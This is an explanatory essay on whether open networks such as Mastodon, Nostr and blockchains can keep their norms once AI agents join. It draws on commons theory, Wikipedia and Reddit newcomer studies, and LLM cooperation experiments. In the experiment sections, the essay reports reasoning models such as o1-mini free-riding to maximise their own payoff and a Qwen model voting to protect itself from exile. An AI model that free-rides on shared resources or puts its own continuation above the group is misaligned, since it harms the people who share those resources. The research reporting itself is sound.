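# Can open decentralized networks keep their norms once autonomous AI agents join them?

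## Open networks, shared resources and norms

An open network is one that anyone may join without permission from a central owner by following its protocol, the public technical rules by which programs on the network exchange messages. Email is the oldest open network still in everyday use. More recent ones include Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr, which mostly carry short public posts, and public blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, which carry payments and small programs. No company or government owns any of these networks as a whole, so nobody can set the terms of membership for everyone on them. Order depends on local administrators, technical limits and habits that members expect of one another. People built all of this with other people in mind, but in 2026 AI agents, programs that act online with little or no human direction, began to join in large numbers.

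### What a stranger can create without permission

An email account is hosted on a server, a computer with its own administrator that connects its accounts to the rest of the network. Anyone with a domain name can set up a mail server, create as many addresses on it as they like and write their own program for reading mail. But the administrators of other servers may file its messages as spam or refuse them, and large providers are wary of servers without a track record.

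Mastodon, which the developer Eugen Rochko released in 2016, is free software for running a small social network on one's own server. The servers exchange posts through ActivityPub, a protocol that the World Wide Web Consortium adopted as a standard in 2018. This exchange is called federation, and an administrator who cuts off another server defederates it. Anyone may start a server or write a client, the program through which a user reads and posts. But each server's administrator decides who can have an account there, and can leave sign-up open, review each application or close sign-up altogether.

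Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which divides the work among several kinds of server. One kind stores users' posts, and others collect posts from across the network and assemble them into timelines. Anyone can run any of these servers or write a client, and users can move their accounts to a different server and keep their followers. But the Bluesky company hosts most accounts itself, so most people join through an ordinary sign-up form.

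Nostr has no sign-up. An account is a pair of cryptographic keys, a secret key that signs posts and a public key that serves as the author's name. A program can generate a pair in well under a second. Anyone may write a client or run a relay, which is a server that stores and passes on signed posts. A relay's administrator may reject posts or charge for them but cannot delete the author's identity.

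An account on a public blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in parallel, is a pair of cryptographic keys, and creating one is free. Anyone may run one of the computers, write a client (usually a wallet) or publish a program on the ledger, though writing to the ledger requires a fee. The designers assumed that one person could hold any number of accounts, so they made influence over which transactions enter the ledger depend on something scarcer, either computing power or money put at stake.

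### Agents and their operators

An AI agent works in a loop. A program sends a language model a task and a description of the current situation, and the model returns an action, such as opening a page or filling in a form. The program carries out the action and sends the result back to the model. The agent's operator is the person or company that runs it and could be held accountable for it.

An agent can get an account in several ways. Its operator may register by hand and give it the password. The agent may complete the sign-up form itself, as happened in a wave of registrations on Mastodon servers in 2026, or generate a key pair if the network requires nothing else. Many personal agents have no account of their own and act inside their users' accounts. OpenAI's Dots browse, send email and make purchases this way, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026).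 An email from such an agent may look to the recipient like any other email from its user.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). This figure does not measure how many of those agents post on open networks. One social network, Moltbook, is intended for agents.

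The difficulty for an open network comes more from who owns the agents than from how many there are. Most software for coordinating agents is built on the assumption that one organisation owns all of them, writes their rules and can inspect everything they do. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, a proposal for governing agents through a blockchain, point out that this assumption fails on the open internet, where agents belong to different parties and come and go. A Mastodon administrator, for example, can write instructions for their own agent, but somebody else writes the instructions for a visiting one.

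### Norms, rules, conventions and code

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people follow because others do and think they should. This definition condenses one from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She treats a rule of behaviour as a social norm when enough members of a group know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation). The second is that they believe enough others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they do not (a normative expectation). Norms are fragile because this preference is conditional. People who come to believe that everyone else has stopped following a norm may stop too, even though nobody's values have changed.

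A convention needs only the empirical expectation that others will follow it. Email users write "Re:" before the subject of a reply because others do, and leaving it out causes a little confusion but no indignation. A written rule exists once someone with authority publishes it, whether or not anyone obeys. A limit in code works without any expectations. For example, Mastodon's standard software rejects a post of more than 500 characters, whoever the author is. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, follows the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in counting technical architecture as an instrument of government on a par with rules.

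Mastodon's content warnings show how norms, written rules and code can overlap in one practice. The software offers an optional field for a short warning, and readers see only the warning until they click. On many servers, members put posts about politics or the plot of a new film behind a warning because they see others do it and expect complaints if they don't. Both of Bicchieri's conditions hold, so the practice is a norm. Administrators also write parts of it down. For example, mastodon.social, one of the largest servers, requires members to mark sexually explicit or violent media as sensitive. Moderators can also set an account so that the software puts all its media behind a warning. A newcomer that reads only the published rules will learn about explicit media but not about film plots.

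On the English Wikipedia, the operator of a bot (an automated account) must disclose that it is one and obtain approval, usually after a trial, before it edits on its own. This is a written rule, and administrators block accounts that break it. It is also a norm among the volunteers who write bots, because they see their colleagues file requests and know those colleagues would disapprove of anyone who didn't. The site's software does little to enforce the rule because it can't reliably tell an undeclared bot's edits from a person's. The rule therefore depends on operators who belong to the community or care about its opinion. An operator who has never heard of the policy has neither of Bicchieri's expectations, which leaves only the threat of a block to enforce it.

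### Open access and the governed commons

Norms of this kind protect things that members share, and the theory of shared resources begins with a pessimistic story. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) describes its usual form, in which many people have access to a fishery or a forest, each decides how much to take, and together they take so much that the stock collapses. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the story famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage, so every herder adds animals until the grass is gone. Readers concluded that somebody must either divide the pasture into private plots or put it under state control.

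Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that Hardin's story of the pasture rests on assumptions that often fail. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom 2000) explains that the standard model assumes anyone can enter, users never talk to each other and they make no effort to change the rules. The model still predicts well where users are strangers who cannot communicate or build trust, such as in ocean fisheries and the stratosphere. Elsewhere people often do better than it predicts. In a study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, those that farmers governed themselves were in better repair, delivered more water and grew more food than those run by a government agency, after controlling for differences in terrain and size. These systems are commons in the strict sense, meaning resources that their users govern under rules, whereas Hardin's pasture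 is an open-access resource.

An open network mixes the two. The network as a whole is open access, since anyone can add a server or key pair. A single Mastodon server with an administrator, a few hundred members and a page of rules is much more like an irrigation village.

Ostrom listed the internet among her examples of common-pool resources, meaning resources that are costly to keep people from using and that each person's use depletes for the rest. Garrido-Merchán gives the argument Ostrom later made with Charlotte Hess that copying information, such as text, does not diminish it, but overuse can exhaust the labour of checking and maintaining it and the machinery that stores and transmits it.

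At least four shared resources on an open network can be used up or degraded: moderators' time, readers' attention, server capacity and trust in accounts. An hour that a moderator spends on one complaint is not available for the next, and a post that fills a place in a timeline pushes another post down. Federation spreads the load on servers, because a Mastodon server keeps copies of posts and images from accounts elsewhere that its members follow. Pollution threatens trust more than overuse does, because each "person" who turns out to be a fabrication makes readers trust the next stranger less. *Polycentric Information Commons* (Mindel, 2018), a dissertation on online communities, wikis and open-source projects, similarly lists congestion and pollution as distinct threats, alongside free-riding.

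The time it took to write a post, usually longer than the time it took to read one, used to ration all four. An agent can write a post with almost no time or money from its operator, but human readers and moderators still need as long as before.

### The eight design principles

Ostrom compared groups that had kept a resource going for generations and found that they shared general features rather than particular rules. She stated these features as eight design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás checked the principles against 91 studies and 77 separate cases of forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. For each principle, they asked whether it was present in a case and whether the group had succeeded. A case fits the theory if the principle was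 present and the group succeeded, or if it was absent and the group failed. They split some of the principles in two, and many cases lacked the information to judge every one, so the total number of cases differs between principles.

| Design principle | In a line | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource, and where it ends | Users: 53 of 63. Resource: 29 of 42 |
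| Congruence | Rules suit local conditions, and benefits match contributions | Conditions: 25 of 30. Contributions: 20 of 22 |
| Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them | 36 of 49 |
| Monitoring | Someone watches the resource and its users, and answers to the users | Monitors present: 50 of 63. Monitors accountable: 35 of 38 |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start mild and grow with repetition or gravity | 25 of 36 |
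| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home | 32 of 42 |
| Right to organise | Outside authorities accept that users make their own rules | 35 of 51 |
| Nested governance | In larger systems, several levels share the work of governing | 34 of 51 |

Two of these results are directly relevant to open networks. Twenty-two of the 24 cases without clear boundaries around the users failed, as did eight of the ten cases in which monitors were not accountable to the users. Nested governance has the weakest record, and its link with success was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

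The figures show only association, and Cox and colleagues relied on the case authors' own accounts of what had happened. Poor outcomes can also lead a community to adopt a rule or practice. In 95 community forests in India, Agrawal and Chhatre found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. A count of moderators per server could mislead in the same way if servers add moderators in response to trouble.

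Critics attacked the boundary principle more than any other. Herders in the Sahel, for instance, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as needed, so a sharp line between members and outsiders would misdescribe how they live. Several of these critics still opposed open access and argued for boundaries that people can negotiate, which is somewhat encouraging for a network that cannot shut outsiders out.

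In Ostrom's model, each user weighs the expected gain from new rules (D) against the effort of agreeing on them (C1), the short-term burden of changing habits (C2) and the long-term burden of monitoring and upkeep (C3). If D is smaller than C1 + C2 + C3 for every user, nothing changes. New rules become feasible once D exceeds that sum for enough users to carry the decision. Monitoring is also vulnerable because everyone benefits from it whether or not they share the work. Agents that are inexpensive to run mainly raise C3. A volunteer who runs a server may reasonably give up if the queue of reports doubles and the work is no more enjoyable than before.

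### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

Groups in the field usually talk and punish at once, so their histories cannot show which of the two does the work. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, separated them by experiment. In the basic design, eight people each divided a stock of tokens between a private market with a fixed return and a shared market whose return depended on everyone's choices. A player with e tokens who put x of them into the shared market earned

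w(e − x) + (x/X) · F(X)

where w is the fixed return, X the group's total in the shared market and F(X) what that market paid out. A large X depressed the return for all. If each player pursued only their own gain, game theory predicted 8 tokens apiece, or 64 in total. The group would have earned far more at 36.

Players who could not communicate overused the shared resource even more than the selfish prediction. After ten such rounds, some groups could talk face to face before deciding privately at their terminals. Nobody enforced their promises, and players learned only the group's total, so they could scold cheats but not identify them. Joint returns still rose sharply. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) stressed that game theory predicts no such effect from "cheap talk".

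Groups that could punish but not talk did worse. Players eagerly paid fees to fine one another, sometimes in revenge for an earlier fine. Overuse of the shared market fell, but the fees and fines cost more than the restraint was worth. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt their own sanctions did best, reaching 90 percent of the maximum after fines were deducted. Ruan and Zhang, who use these experiments as a benchmark for agents, give a wider range, from 37 percent without communication to between 97 and 100 percent with repeated talk and self-imposed sanctions.

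Players in these groups could not copy themselves or leave and return under a new identity, and anyone who made a promise would still be there in the next round. Much of the effect of talking may depend on these conditions, which an open network does not guarantee.

### Small villages and large networks

Ostrom's successful groups were small and their members stayed. The irrigation systems she cites had between 7 and 475 users, and within that range size had no measurable effect on performance. Mastodon alone has millions of accounts. Many of her farmers also depended on the resource for their living and expected their grandchildren to do so, whereas a person can quickly abandon a social media account. Singleton and Taylor, two early critics, thought the decisive feature of her cases was that the members were vulnerable to one another. An agent with a disposable account hardly seems vulnerable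 to anyone. Stable membership also mattered. Ostrom observed that new settlers sometimes simply learn the local rules, but are often highly disruptive when they dispute what the rules mean and make them harder to enforce.

The theory's own answer to the objection about scale is nested governance. Base units stay small enough for people to talk to each other, and larger units handle problems that spill over between them. Federation already has roughly this structure, with servers as the base units. But nesting has the least evidence of the principles, and Cox and colleagues say they have no empirical answer to the objection. The principles they consider most likely to carry over to larger systems are proportionate costs and benefits, conflict resolution, nesting and participation in rule-making, but not boundaries, monitoring or graduated sanctions. Nesting also assumes that each base unit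 knows who its members are, which cheap AI agents put in doubt.

That leaves three questions, about boundaries, monitoring and sanctions. Who may join, when one operator can create any number of newcomers that look like separate people? Who will notice that a member has broken a norm and trace the breach to an operator, when breaking a norm takes less work than detecting the breach? What penalty can deter a participant who loses an account and can immediately open another?

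## How communities lose their norms when newcomers arrive

Online communities that let almost anyone join have been taking in newcomers for more than thirty years, and longtime members have complained about it for nearly as long. Their complaints are sometimes justified, but they treat several different problems as one. Some communities have also taken in huge numbers of newcomers without much visible damage.

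### What norm erosion is

Norm erosion is a lasting fall in how widely members follow and enforce a norm, without any decision to change it. Enforcement matters as much as obedience. If half the posts about a new film on a Mastodon server lack a content warning but people still complain, a newcomer can tell that others think posts should have one. Once the complaints stop too, the newcomer has little reason to hold either of Bicchieri's two expectations, that others follow the norm and that others think people should follow it.

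A deliberate change in a community's norms can look from outside like one caused by newcomers. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016), a study of how Reddit users' behaviour changes over time, gives the example of Digg, a link-sharing site whose owners abruptly changed how people behaved there by launching a new version. In 2006, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales urged its editors to put quality ahead of quantity, and they went on to reject new articles at a much higher rate. *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* (Joseph, 2025) recounts how far-right nationalists took over all the administrators' positions on the Croatian Wikipedia and banned people who disagreed with them. The wider Wikipedia community needed ten years to put this right. Better habits among ordinary members would probably not have prevented the takeover.

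Losing members and losing norms are separate problems, but they are linked because members who leave no longer correct anyone. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's community newspaper, warned that most of the large language editions were losing contributors and, with them, the ability to keep quality high.

Spam contributes to the erosion of norms mainly by using up time that moderators would otherwise spend on newcomers who mean well. Spammers aren't trying to belong, and moderators can delete every advertisement without changing what members expect of one another.

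### Usenet's Septembers

The best-known story of norm erosion comes from Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Each September a new class of university students got access, broke the groups' customs and annoyed the regulars. The students eventually learned the customs or left. Then America Online, a popular commercial service, gave all its customers access, and the newcomers never stopped coming. Veterans called this the Eternal September. *Better When It Was Smaller* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) dates America Online's arrival to September 1993, while *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016) puts it in 1994.

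Course slides from Stanford University define an Eternal September as the permanent destruction of a community's norms by an influx of newcomers, and give Usenet as the original case. The evidence is mostly veterans' own testimony, without a count of how many people followed the customs before and after, and those who complained loudest had the most to lose. The case is still useful because the same groups had coped with ignorant new students every autumn for years. America Online's customers were probably no more ignorant than the students, but there were far more of them and they gave the regulars no time to recover.

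### The dilution argument

The usual explanation of what happened to Usenet can be called the dilution argument. It has four premises:

1. Newcomers learn norms by imitating what they see and from members who correct them.
2. Correcting someone takes a veteran's time.
3. Newcomers can arrive faster than veterans can correct them.
4. The next arrivals take uncorrected conduct as their model.

If all four hold, a norm can collapse even if nobody opposes it. Slowing arrivals afterwards may not bring it back, because by then most members are setting the wrong example.

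Suppose a community has 50 veterans, and each can correct four newcomers a week, or 200 in total. They can correct every newcomer if 150 arrive each week, but if 2,000 arrive, they miss 1,800. If everyone posts equally often, every correction works and nobody leaves, only 250 of the 2,050 members follow the norm after one week. A newcomer who goes by what others do will then see it broken in about seven out of eight posts.

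By the same arithmetic, a community might cope by making corrections faster. If software let each veteran correct 40 people a week, the original 50 could deal with all 2,000. The community could also turn newcomers into correctors. If everyone whom a veteran corrects starts correcting others the following week, the number of correctors grows fivefold each week and the community clears its backlog in the third week. If only one in ten does so, the correctors don't catch up with the weekly inflow until the eighth week, and by then more than 9,000 uncorrected members are setting the example. The argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly a newcomer starts upholding the norm.

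### How long members go on learning

There is good evidence that newcomers imitate. *No Country for Old Members* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil et al., 2013) analysed every post on two beer-discussion sites, each more than ten years old, and tracked which expressions were in fashion at any time and which members used them. For example, reviewers on one site referred to a beer's smell as either "aroma" or "S", according to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study. New members gradually picked up the local usage, and many then began coining expressions and adopting other people's. Their language stopped changing about a third of the way through their time on the site, whether they stayed for one year or ten.

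Long-standing members hold on to the usage of their early years, which the rest of the community may since have dropped, so the norms they defend may be out of date. Some complaints about newcomers may therefore come from people who haven't kept up with an ordinary change in taste.

The beer study only partly supports the dilution argument. Writing "S" is a convention, and presumably nobody minded when a reviewer wrote "aroma", so the study is evidence of imitation but offers very little evidence about correction. People also keep some ability to adapt. *All Who Wander* (Tan and Lee, 2015) followed 157,000 Reddit users who had each posted at least 50 times. On average, they posted in about five communities in their first ten posts and tried two or three new ones in every ten posts after that. Their language differed from one community to the next even when Tan and Lee excluded words tied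 to the topic. Someone with settled habits on one Mastodon server could probably still learn the habits of another.

### Wikipedia's cheaper corrections

Wikipedia chose to make bad edits easier to correct. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic* (Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues, 2012) describes the site's historical problem as too much participation, particularly by people who did not share the veterans' norms. The number of editors making at least five edits a month rose from hundreds in 2001 to a peak of 56,400 in March 2007. In 2006, after vandals scattered references to the cartoon character Squidward across the encyclopedia, an administrator wrote a bot that spotted damaging edits. A later bot, ClueBot NG, undid more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Other programs sped up the work but left the decisions to people. Huggle, for instance, shows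 a volunteer one suspect edit after another, and the volunteer approves or undoes each with a single click.

In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues studied what happened to well-meaning newcomers on Wikipedia. They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and, with help from experienced Wikipedians, sorted them by their first edits without seeing the dates. The categories were vandals, people who did damage for fun, sincere but unproductive editors, and valuable editors. The last two categories, which covered editors acting in good faith, fell from 92.2 percent of newcomers in early 2005 to 79.8 percent a year later, then held roughly steady.

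The share of good-faith newcomers to Wikipedia who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1 percent in early 2006 to 18.2 percent in early 2007. Over the same period, the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent, and it did not recover. Halfaker and colleagues had the impression that most of these rejections came from misunderstandings of the community's norms. So Wikipedia was turning away many people it might have won over by correcting them patiently.

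In the statistical model, a good-faith newcomer whose work an editor undid in the first session had about 40 percent lower odds of staying than one whose work stood. Rejection through an automated tool lowered the odds further, although the estimate for good-faith newcomers is very imprecise. Newcomers who received a message from another editor had roughly twice the odds of staying. That figure probably overstates the effect of the messages, since people who stay longer have more chances to receive one.

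One norm that did erode on Wikipedia during these years applied to veteran editors. By long custom, one editor may change an article without asking first, another may undo the change, and the two then discuss it on the article's talk page. Halfaker and colleagues measured how often experienced editors replied when a newcomer tried to start that discussion. Those who had undone the edit by hand replied 67 percent of the time in 2005 and 56 percent in 2010. Users of Twinkle, a tool that adds buttons to the ordinary web page, replied 53 percent of the time, and users of Huggle 7 percent. The major bots never replied, though 918 newcomers tried to talk to them. No one had decided to abolish the discussion, but the tools made it easy to skip.

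*Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Wikimedia Foundation tried to restore some human contact through the Teahouse, a pilot project to support new editors.

None of this proves that rejection caused Wikipedia's decline. Newcomers became less likely to stay over the years even when nobody undid their edits, so something else also contributed. Facebook and smartphones were spreading at about the same time and could have drawn people away. *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) addressed this problem by studying more than 700 wikis on Wikia, a hosting service used mostly by fans of games and television. These wikis began in different years, so an outside event would have hit them at different ages. On average they grew for three or four years and then declined. Newcomers whose edits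 were undone had about half the odds of staying, much as on Wikipedia, and established members' rules became harder to change as a wiki aged.

The Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), a summary of the same work, concludes that Facebook and smartphones are unlikely to explain the pattern, because it recurs at the same stage of a wiki's life in different years. But the wikis used too few bots to show whether automated rejection discourages people more than manual rejection, so the evidence for that finding still comes only from Wikipedia. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also warn against drawing causal conclusions from observational data.

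Hill has since described the decline as a consequence of defending a successful site. In Joseph's account of Hill's research, new content on such sites begins to fall after five to seven years, while attempts to contribute keep rising. More of the people trying to contribute want to do mischief, so the members raise the barriers. Hill considers this a rational response, even though the barriers stop good contributions as well as bad ones. A community can evidently keep its standards for years this way while running out of newcomers who could become veterans.

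### Communities that absorbed a crowd

The best evidence against the dilution argument comes from Reddit. The site consists of thousands of communities called subreddits, and for some years its administrators automatically subscribed every new user to a list of default ones. A subreddit added to the list gained a mass audience almost overnight.

NoSleep, a subreddit for horror stories, had a norm that was unusually easy to break. Everyone who comments must act as if the story were true, so even "nice story" is a violation. The subreddit took four years to reach 240,000 subscribers. After it became a default subreddit on May 7, 2014, that number doubled in less than a month. Kiene and colleagues interviewed 12 people, including moderators, writers and readers who seldom commented. The interviewees agreed that NoSleep had grown without getting much worse.

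The interviews pointed to several protections that worked together. About a dozen moderators enforced the rules strictly and used a private subreddit to keep their decisions consistent. Ordinary members voted down comments that broke the illusion until Reddit's software hid them, and one reader said this made a comment go away as if it had never happened. In terms of the worked example, any NoSleep member could help correct a newcomer with one click. Software called AutoModerator caught simple violations, and the empty comment box displayed a reminder of the rules. Each author could submit only one story every 24 hours, which limited the harm any one newcomer could do.

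The strictness had drawbacks. After the influx, the moderators barred stories about supernatural things such as demons or vampires because they could not rely on newcomers to make them believable. One writer said he contributed less as a result, and a reader found the comments somewhat contrived. Kiene and colleagues acknowledge that they could recruit only one former member, so the study mostly lacks the views of people the change drove away.

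Lin and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale, using 45.7 million comments from ten subreddits, including NoSleep, that became defaults in 2013 or 2014. They compared the year before the change with the six months of upheaval and the year after. The average comment score (upvotes minus downvotes) fell by about a third of a point, then rose above its old level. Scores were higher in months when moderators deleted more than about a tenth of comments. Complaints such as "shitpost" became slightly rarer, and the mix of topics did not drift towards that of Reddit as a whole. The one lasting change was that users concentrated on a smaller share of the posts.

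These results show that a sudden influx of newcomers does not necessarily ruin a community, but they are weaker evidence about norms. Newcomers vote too, and if they had displaced an old custom, they would be unlikely to downvote others for ignoring it. Lin and colleagues did not separate veterans' votes from newcomers', and they say that veterans may have been less happy. Scores also rose in a comparison subreddit that never became a default, so the influx may not have caused the increase. Reddit's administrators chose which subreddits became defaults, and presumably did not pick struggling ones.

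Many of the newcomers also never said anything, so nobody had to correct them. After an initial jump, the number of people commenting on NoSleep each month grew by only about 8 percent over the following year, while its subscriber count kept growing rapidly.

A simple model that Lin and colleagues offer to explain such growth patterns also suggests why the trouble was brief. If M is the number of active members in a month, p the share who leave each month and c the number who join, then

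M(next month) = (1 − p) · M + c

If c people join each month and a fraction p of members leave, the community stops growing when it reaches M = c/p members. At that size, each month's newcomers make up a fraction p of the membership, however large c is. For example, if a tenth of members leave each month and 100 people join, the community settles at 1,000. If arrivals then jump to 1,000 a month, more than half of the next month's 1,900 members are new. But the community eventually settles at 10,000, and the proportion of newcomers returns to a tenth. On this model, a surge is dangerous mainly in its first months, and a community that survives them has a fair chance.

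Small communities may find those months harder. According to HackerNoon's *How News Cycles and New Users Shake Up Reddit*, Chan and colleagues found that sudden spikes in users disrupted small communities more than large ones. This is a concern for open networks, where a server may have a few hundred members and one volunteer in charge.

### The same premises with agents

An AI agent can read all of a server's rules and much of its archive before its first post. Few of America Online's customers probably did anything similar. This should help agents follow written rules, but experiments are needed to find out whether they also pick up unwritten customs.

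Correction is less dependable. A person usually remembers being corrected, but an agent may begin its next task with no memory of it unless its operator's software stores the exchange and supplies it again. In the worked example, 50 veterans coped easily with 150 arrivals a week because each newcomer needed one correction. If the arrivals are agents that need the same correction every week, the veterans face 300 corrections in the second week and can make only 200. Waiting doesn't help, because these agents never stop needing correction.

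But an operator who accepts a correction can rewrite the instructions for all their agents at once. If 2,000 arrivals belong to one cooperative operator, a single conversation may be enough to correct them all. The number of operators then matters more than the number of agents, provided that veterans can find out who the operators are.

Automated rejection also affects people and agents differently. Huggle's curt treatment put off people who might have become good editors, whereas an agent has no feelings to hurt. But software that can't tell the two apart will treat a shy human newcomer as brusquely as an agent.

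New agents seem more likely than new people to arrive faster than a community can correct them. America Online had a finite number of customers, and many new NoSleep subscribers only read. Operators set up many agents to post, and one operator can start thousands. Rapid turnover would make this worse. In Lin and colleagues' model, the long-run proportion of newcomers equals the proportion of members who leave. If operators discard half of all active accounts each month, half of the active accounts will always be new, and the community would never reach the calmer period that followed the surge on Reddit.

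Labeling automated accounts can then partly determine whether everyone else follows the agents' example. A norm depends on what people believe others do, and a person who can see that an account is automated may not count it among those others. Without labels, 1,800 agents ignoring a custom would give people as much reason to think it had died out as 1,800 people ignoring it. An agent that imitates recent posts would also copy the agents that ignore the custom.

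## Whether AI agents learn, follow and enforce norms

A new member of a Mastodon server has to obey the published rules. Working out the unwritten customs, such as putting content warnings on posts about film plots, is harder. Some members also have to correct others, which takes time and may start a quarrel. AI agents could be good at one of these things and bad at the others, so evidence that they obey rules doesn't show that they will learn customs or enforce them.

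### Conventions that agents pick up from each other

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether agents can arrive at a shared convention without being told to. The experiments used groups of 24 to 200 agents running on several versions of Llama or on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a short list, gaining points if their picks matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. Whole groups still settled on a single name.

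The researchers then added agents that always gave the same alternative name. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest of the group switched to that name, though the share required varied widely between models. On an open network, one operator with many accounts could create such a minority.

This is good evidence that agents can pick up a convention, but weaker evidence about norms. Both players gained by matching, whereas following a norm is often slightly inconvenient. Each agent could also see from its score straight away whether it had guessed correctly, while a newcomer to a Mastodon server who leaves out a content warning may get no response.

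### Sharing a fishery

Much of the work on cooperation builds on GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Agents share a lake, decide each month how many tons of fish to catch, and then discuss the results. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or polluting factories. According to the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each run had five agents running the same model and lasted 12 months. Ruan and Zhang report that the best model's survival rate was below 54 percent.

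Piatti and colleagues also tried telling each agent how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. Groups then managed the lake better, but knowing the safe limit left the agents less to work out for themselves.

The 2024 models are now well out of date. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports a harder version of the experiment with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Five agents again shared a lake, for up to 12 rounds. The fish they left doubled before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, they could take 50 fish a round indefinitely, and the group needed 35, or 7 per agent. In the harshest version, capacity shrank to 56 and the sustainable catch to 28, enough for only four agents.

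In half of the main runs, agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law could cap catches, impose penalties, share out savings or exile a member. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved in 75 percent of runs with lawmaking, compared with 52.5 percent of runs without it. This difference may have been due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for running six tests. In the harshest version, the share was only 2.5 percent with lawmaking and 0 percent without it.

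The agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. Bills whose preview named the member to be exiled made up 16.9 percent of the 2,171 proposals, and only 1.6 percent of those bills passed. Rehm then kept one exile law the same and changed what the voters saw. The law passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named the member to be exiled, and 55 percent when the exile would happen only in a later crisis. Agents also protected themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own bills 85 percent of the time when they turned out to exile another agent, and 3 percent when they turned out to exile Qwen itself.

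These votes suggest that an agent's willingness to impose a severe penalty depends heavily on how the choice is presented. In another test, one sentence of framing raised approval of an agent's own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. An operator could presumably have a similar effect through the instructions they write for an agent. The votes aren't a direct test of norm enforcement, though, because the exiled member need not have done anything wrong, and refusing to exile a blameless member is arguably to the agents' credit.

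### Paying to punish

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested enforcement more directly, using a program called SanctSim. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. An agent that contributed c tokens kept

(20 − c) + 1.6 · C/N

where C was the group's total contribution and N the number of members. In a group of seven, each token contributed was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent who gave it. Agents could choose a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, and could spend one either to give another member a token or to take three away.

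The table compares the models with the people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. A free-rider here is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
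| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The lower five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some, but not all, of these models decided to free-ride after reasoning about the problem. For example, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each. In Rehm's harshest fishery, extended reasoning raised the share of successful runs from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and all 11 successes involved removing members.

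Every model preferred rewards to punishments, and the game's rules gave them reason to. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so the group loses nothing, whereas each punishment destroys four tokens. The agents' labels also changed every round, so no agent could track a free-rider from one round to the next. But rewards would do little to influence a visitor to an open network who doesn't care whether the members approve.

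Some evidence also suggests that agents respond badly to punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares agents with people in a similar contribution game. The chance to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the agents'. How much punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it handed out in the next, so agents showed little sign of the revenge that Ostrom's players sometimes took.

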